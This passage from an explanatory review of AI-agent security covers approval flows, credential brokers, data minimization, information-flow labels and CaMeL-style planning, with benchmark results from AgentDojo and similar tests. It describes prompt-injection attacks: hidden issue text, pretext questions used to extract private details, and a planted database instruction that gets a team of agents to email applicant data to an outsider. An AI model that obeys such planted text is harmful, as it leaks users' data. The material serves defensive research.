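Reducing the number of requests may therefore help more than adding reviewers. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company lets its own agents run some routine commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, without asking. Administrators set controls that users can't override, which can prevent the "Always Allow" habit. Even viewing a change carries some risk, because it can contain planted instructions like those Guan's team used.

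Even a careful reviewer may also see something different from what the agent sees. GitHub hides some text when it displays an issue to people, but most agents receive all of it. In one of Guan's attacks, the victim saw an innocent request and assigned it to the agent, which also read the hidden instructions. Fendley and colleagues describe an attack in which an outsider shows the reviewer harmless text, then changes it before the agent reads it. Approving the final action is safer than approving the task, because a reviewer who sees "pay 9,000 to a new account" and knows the company owes nobody that sum can refuse the payment without finding the hidden text in the invoice.

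Approval also brings back a person who can be coerced. Ganesan's design sends requests to the approver's own phone, which is convenient when an agent is working in a distant data centre. But a gang could hold the approver at home, hijack the agent and force the approver to confirm the agent's requests. The design's security analysis does not cover an approver who knowingly approves something harmful. A company worried about coercion could require a second approver elsewhere and a delay long enough for someone to notice that the first is missing. The approvers' names would also be worth keeping private, because the Belfast gang defeated dual control by holding both keyholders' families.

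### One store for every key

A broker that serves many agents holds many keys, and Jin and colleagues call it a high-value target. Suppose a company has 20 agents, each with its own key and a 2 per cent chance of losing it in a year. The company has a 33 per cent chance of losing at least one key (1 − 0.98²⁰), and loses 0.4 keys a year on average. If it moves all 20 keys to a broker with a 2 per cent chance of being broken into in a year, the average loss is the same, but a single break-in loses all 20. The broker reduces the average loss only if it is harder to break into than a single agent.

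The software that holds the credentials is probably harder to trick than the agent, because it checks addresses and forms by fixed rules and doesn't follow instructions in the text it handles. But stored credentials can still be stolen. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to credentials that users had stored with it and advised those users to replace their credentials.

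CapSeal does not protect against someone with full control of the computer it runs on. Jin and colleagues suggest moving the broker into a protected area of the processor, which would make its secrets harder to read even for someone who controlled the rest of the machine. A company could also use a threshold scheme to split a signing key among several brokers, but the agents would then stop working if too few brokers were running.

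Running a separate broker for each group of agents is a simpler way to limit the damage. Maiti's design does this by giving each agent its own container of keys. The company then has more brokers to maintain, and Maiti had already found that security settings grew inconsistent across just nine agents.

### Emergency access

When CapSeal relies on an outside program to apply its policy and that program doesn't answer, the broker refuses the request. This stops an attacker from bypassing the policy by disabling the program, but a network outage could also cut an agent off from the credentials it needs to repair the network.

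Companies often keep an emergency credential for such cases, which a person can use directly. That person can then be coerced, like a cashier who knows the safe's combination. Ontario forbids any override on pharmacy safes because a robber would demand it. A pharmacy can wait five minutes for narcotics, but a hospital may not be able to wait until Monday for its patient records.

A compromise would be to seal the emergency credential, require two people to open it, alert others as soon as they do, and replace it afterwards. IANA accepts a similar weakness when it lets staff drill open deposit boxes while being filmed. The company also has to rehearse using the emergency credential, because it won't work when needed if it still depends on the approver's phone or the broken broker.

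Stopping an agent should be easier than giving it emergency powers. In Ganesan's proposal, one administrator, acting alone, can revoke an agent's credential. GitHub's mass revocation after the Nx attack shows how effective revoking credentials can be. Someone could shut down a company's work by threatening a person who has this power, but the company can restore a credential more easily than it can take back a published secret.

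### Who can answer a lawful demand

A court can order a company to produce records even if the company's AI agent holds no key. Investigators can request records stored on GitHub from GitHub itself, without the company's credential. If they need the credential, they can ask whoever runs the broker.

The answer therefore depends on who runs the broker. A company that runs its own will normally receive the order itself and can contest it. If an outside provider keeps the credentials, the order may go to the provider, and American courts can sometimes forbid the provider from telling its customer. Kenney and colleagues did not verify which administrators have access to Corvic's vault or how Corvic manages its encryption keys, so their test doesn't show whether Corvic could hand over a stored credential.

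Requiring two administrators to open the vault protects against a dishonest employee but offers little protection against a court, which can order the company to have both open it. Key holders in separate organisations or countries would be harder to compel, as with the officers who guard the internet's root key. With Ganesan's hardware keys, nobody could hand over a copy, but an authority could still order the company to use the key. A court may also have little sympathy for a company that deliberately made itself unable to comply.

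The logs are also open to such demands. Ganesan's authenticator would record what each agent did, to what, and under whose mandate. This would help an employee prove that a hijacked agent, not the employee, had moved the money, which neither Werckle nor Ward could easily do. The same record would show an investigator, or a thief who broke in, everything the agent had done and who had authorised it.

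## Limiting what each AI agent is told

Some secrets are useful only if the agent reads them. An agent that negotiates a price has to know how much its user will pay, and an agent that books a medical appointment needs some of the patient's medical details. A credential broker can log in to the clinic's booking system for the agent, but it can't answer the clinic's questions about the patient.

Suppose a patient asks an AI assistant to book an appointment about a painful knee. The clinic needs the patient's name, phone number, latex allergy and list of medicines, but the patient's file also contains a therapist's notes and a Social Security number. If the assistant has the whole file in its context, anyone who controls the clinic's side of the conversation can try to talk it into revealing those too. A developer can remove them before the assistant sees the file, or use software that tracks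 each item and stops it from going to the wrong place.

### Filtering the file first

Data minimization means giving an agent only the data its task requires, which is need-to-know applied to a program. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, used two language models for this. In the knee example, their design would work as follows:

1. The patient states the task before the assistant has any contact with the clinic.
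2. One model, the minimizer, reads the task, the file and a general rule about sharing only what the goal requires. It decides field by field what the assistant may reveal.
3. Another model receives only the approved fields and talks to the clinic.
4. If the clinic asks for anything else, this model has nothing to give. It can pass the request to the patient, who may approve that one item. A doctor might have a good reason to ask about exercise, for example, which the patient didn't think to mention.

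Nothing the clinic writes reaches the minimizer, so a dishonest clinic can deceive the model it talks to but can get at most the fields the minimizer approved.

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this on 20 invented people with 26 personal details each. The tasks included answering questions from a doctor's office before an appointment. Some questions were plain, while others came with a false reason to answer, such as a claim that an alien invasion would destroy the Earth unless the agent revealed the user's age.

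| Model | Private details protected: whole file, plain question | Private details protected: whole file, false reason | Private details protected: filtered file, false reason | Proper questions answered: whole file | Proper questions answered: filtered file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94% | 45% | 97% | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 31% | 87% | 80% | 79% |
| Mistral Large | 89% | 35% | 91% | 87% | 83% |

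The last two columns show the results for plain questions. With Gemini Ultra, the filter prevented about one proper answer in ten. If a clinic asked ten such questions and the failures were independent, it would get all ten answers only about 30 per cent of the time (0.887¹⁰), so the assistant would often have to go back to the patient.

Gemini Ultra had also written the answer key for which details were appropriate to share, so its score is probably inflated. Newer models would be harder to fool with a story about aliens. The filter's main advantage doesn't depend on how easily a model is fooled, because the model in the conversation can't reveal information it never received.

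### A fresh agent for each task

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea in a design called AgentSandbox. A persistent agent keeps the patient's profile and never talks to outsiders. For each task it creates a temporary agent, which, like a member of a clandestine cell, knows about only one job. The temporary agent gets its data through a minimizer. A firewall checks the form of every message between the temporary agent and the outside world, and a filter checks its results before they reach the persistent agent. The system then discards the temporary agent, so any instructions planted in the clinic's reply should disappear with it instead of affecting next week's pharmacy order.

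Zhang and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated workplaces, banks, travel sites and chat channels, where attackers plant instructions in the text the agent reads. With GPT-4o, the average success rate of attacks fell from 44 to 4 per cent. Without an attack, the protected agent completed 82 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent.

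That is a small loss for a large gain in security. But AgentDojo counts an attack as successful when the agent does what the attacker wanted, which is often an action such as a payment. All the parts of AgentSandbox were also running together, so the result doesn't show how well the minimizer alone protects a medical file.

### Labels and the Bell–LaPadula rule

A minimizer can't control what happens to a detail after releasing it. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the label whenever a program tries to send the data somewhere.

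The classic secrecy rule comes from a 1973 report by D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula. In terms of government clearances, nobody may read a document above their own level, and a program that has read Top Secret material may not write to a file that people with only Secret clearance can open. The ban on writing downwards stops a cleared person, or a hijacked program running on that person's behalf, from passing secrets to people without clearance. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) pairs the secrecy rule with K. J. Biba's trust rule, which bars unreliable data from influencing actions that require reliable data. For instance, the assistant should not let a stranger's email determine where it sends the patient's file.

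Labels can also list who may read something. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines such lists by keeping only the names that appear on every list. Suppose the patient, the family doctor and the clinic may read the allergy list, while only the patient and the therapist may read the therapist's notes. Only the patient may then read a text based on both.

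### Why labels spread

If the assistant reads the allergy list and the therapist's notes and then writes to the clinic, software can't tell which words depended on the notes. Checking whether the message mentions therapy isn't enough, since some models in Holtzman and West's experiment wrote stories that gave away a secret word without containing it. Costa and colleagues therefore label everything a model writes as if it contained everything the model has read.

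This is safe but very restrictive. Once the therapist's notes are in the context, the software blocks any message to the clinic, even one that says only "Tuesday at ten". After reading a few documents with different lists of permitted readers, an agent may not be allowed to write to anyone.

Costa and colleagues mention a more precise method, which finds the inputs that actually influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. In the example, the model would write the message again using only the allergy list.

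### Planning without reading the file

Another solution is to keep sensitive or untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, does this with two models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* For the knee appointment, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the patient's request and a description of the available tools, but not the file. It writes a short program to fetch the list of allergies, find a free appointment and send the details to the clinic.
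2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores each result in a variable. The planning model can refer to the variable by name but never sees what is in it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the file where necessary and extracts the allergies.
4. Before each step that uses a tool, the software checks where the data came from and who may receive it.

An instruction planted in the file can't add a step to the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that it can still change the value of a variable, such as the clinic's address, so the system also needs the check in step 4.

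The planning model has to prepare for every possibility in advance because it can't look at the file and revise the plan. FIDES, a more flexible system built by Costa and colleagues, lets its planning model open a variable, but the variable's label restricts everything the model does afterwards. The planning model can also have the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient is allergic to latex. The answer reveals little and leaves almost no room for a planted instruction.

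However, many small answers can together reveal a whole secret. Thirty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any nine-digit Social Security number, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. Similarly, if the most the patient will pay for a private appointment is a whole number below 1,000, a clinic could find that limit in ten questions by asking whether particular prices are acceptable. A system that releases such answers therefore has to limit how many it gives.

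### What the checks cost

The label checks block nearly all attacks in tests, but they also block a lot of legitimate work. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, has the model write a complete plan before any tool runs, then rejects the plan if any step breaks a rule. SPA also keeps the labels on stored results, so an untrusted document is still treated as untrusted when the agent uses it later.

| Defence, tested on AgentDojo | Model | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
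|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSandbox | GPT-4o | 44% | 4% | 84% | 82% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 152 | 0 | 84% | 50% |
| SPA's label checks | GPT-5.4 nano | 4 of 949 | 0 | 53% | 29% |

Costa and colleagues also added the checks to an ordinary agent that kept everything in its context. This stopped every attack too, but the agent completed only 42 per cent of tasks, about 8 percentage points less than the agent that hid data in variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, the gap grew to 16 points.

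In SPA, the label checks don't seem worth the lost tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark. Planning everything in advance had already stopped all but four attacks. The checks stopped those four, but they cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. However, AgentDojo's attacks are fairly simple, and a better attacker might have got more attacks past the planning stage.

These figures are also weak evidence of how many more tasks agents would fail if they had to keep a medical file secret. SPA refused plans mostly because they used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data. Costa and colleagues had FIDES hide data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no secrecy rules at all. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark where a team of agents carries out professional tasks, agents using CaMeL completed 21.6 percentage points fewer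 tasks than unprotected agents on average, but only 13.4 points fewer with the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Planning without seeing the data therefore seems to reduce performance less as models improve. Nobody has shown the same for secrecy rules, which block some messages however capable the model is.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that such comparisons count every blocked action as a failure, when a real agent could ask a person for approval. Their system, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planning model the rules, so that the model can avoid breaking them, and by letting a person vouch for a whole document. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, the person approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. Prudentia completed up to 9 per cent more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES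 without human help, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

Kolluri and colleagues gave people no similar way to declare a private document safe to release, because whether release is safe depends too much on the situation. The patient could vouch for the clinic's email once, but would have to approve each disclosure that the rules did not already allow.

Labels can also fail to cover what an action reveals. Suppose the assistant books an oncologist only if a test result is abnormal. The booking suggests a possible cancer even if the message contains no medical details. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not prevent outsiders from drawing such conclusions from the agent's choices. SPA does cover them, because any step that depends on the test result inherits the result's label. But this could also block the booking the patient asked for. The Allied commanders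 who used Ultra could use a reconnaissance flight to hide such a clue, but an assistant has no obvious equivalent.

### Who decides what the agent needs

Filters and labels both depend on someone deciding who needs what information. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs because the app always does the same few things. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent gets its task in a sentence or two of ordinary language, so its permissions have to be worked out from that description. If the user asks for something else, the permissions must change too. Restarting the agent with an empty context is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned.

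Deciding what to share is much harder when the request is vague. In one of Bagdasarian and colleagues' scenarios, the agent had to answer a pharmacist's questions when booking a flu vaccination. When the minimizer was told this, the system protected 99.7 per cent of the details it should have withheld. When it was told only that the task concerned health, the figure fell to 56.7 per cent. Models can produce odd results even when the task is clear. Gemini Ultra's output said that a job applicant should reveal holiday preferences because an employer might need them to plan shifts.

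*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys three ways to set an agent's permissions: an organisation can write rules, or software can derive permissions from the task or predict them from the user's past choices. Written rules are the easiest to check but cover only what somebody foresaw. Permissions can also go out of date during a task. If a patient withdraws consent while a message to a clinic is waiting to go out, the system has to check again before sending it.

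Zhou and Zhang also distinguish information that may influence a decision from authority to make it. A clinic's form that asks for a Social Security number is some evidence that the clinic wants one, but only the patient, or a rule the patient has accepted, can give the assistant permission to provide it. A dishonest clinic may then pressure the patient instead, by giving the assistant a false story to pass on.

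*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate program that can release or withhold information, or shorten, mask or reword it, depending on who asks. The program might tell the clinic's receptionist only that the patient has an allergy, and tell the doctor which one. Li and colleagues have not tested the idea, and a program that rewords a secret may reveal more than it should.

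### Harmless facts that combine

A filter that considers one field at a time can miss what the fields reveal together. Bagdasarian and colleagues found that an email address made up of a first and last name gives away the person's name and often suggests their gender and ethnicity. In a medical file, the list of medicines can reveal the diagnosis. If the patient takes lithium, the clinic can guess that the therapist's notes concern bipolar disorder. A filter could hide the diagnosis from the clinic only by also hiding the lithium, which would put the patient at risk because common painkillers for a sore knee can raise lithium in the blood to a dangerous level.

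Facts that are harmless alone can also identify someone when combined. In a town of 50,000 people whose ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there are about 58,000 combinations of sex and date of birth. Roughly two people in five would share theirs with no one else in town, so removing their names from medical records that list sex and date of birth would not make them anonymous.

Ordinary labels don't catch this, because two facts labelled public are still labelled public when combined. US government secrecy rules let officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if they reveal something more when put together. A developer could give certain combinations their own label, or record what each recipient has already learned. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents, which records what an agent has done in a session and blocks forbidden combinations of actions. Somebody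 still has to work out the dangerous combinations beforehand. The record also doesn't help if a clinic and a pharmacy each receive half of the information and share what they received.

### Teams of agents with separate information

A developer could also divide the task of arranging the appointment among several agents. One would read the medical file, another search the calendar, and a third write to the clinic. An attacker who hijacked the calendar agent would find no medical details in its context.

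The separation can fail where the agents communicate. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants from a database. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both ignored it, because CaMeL kept it out of their planning. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which sent messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and emailed the data to the outsider as well.

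Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately, and passes only the instructions to the receiving agent's planning model. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL's task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of separate CaMeL agents, and less than one point lower with the two strongest models.

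Agents also have to decide what to tell one another. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tests this in simulated workplaces where each agent has private facts and rules about sharing them. Agents score higher for giving the right information to the right colleague and asking for what they need, and are penalised for serious breaches of privacy. The best model scored 0.62 out of 1.

There is some direct evidence that separating information makes teams worse at their work. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) had "directors" with different information guide a "builder", and found that strict separation made coordination harder. Letting the models explore closed the gap with teams that had no separation. *TeamGym* (2026) makes the most direct comparison, using problems from law, finance, medicine and software engineering. It gives one model all the important facts, then divides the same facts among a team, and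 measures the difference in performance, which it calls a "communication gap".

Giving every agent all the information would not solve every problem, because teams also use what they know badly. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of models performed 6.3 to 41.1 per cent worse than they should have, even when they knew which member was the expert. They tended to compromise between opinions instead of following the expert's, and larger teams compromised more. However, compromising made it harder for a hostile member to mislead them.

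None of these four teamwork studies measures how much harder it is for an attacker to extract a secret that is divided among a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues did test attacks, but without rules about who could see which data. The evidence doesn't yet show whether dividing a patient's file among several agents protects it better than giving one agent a filtered copy.
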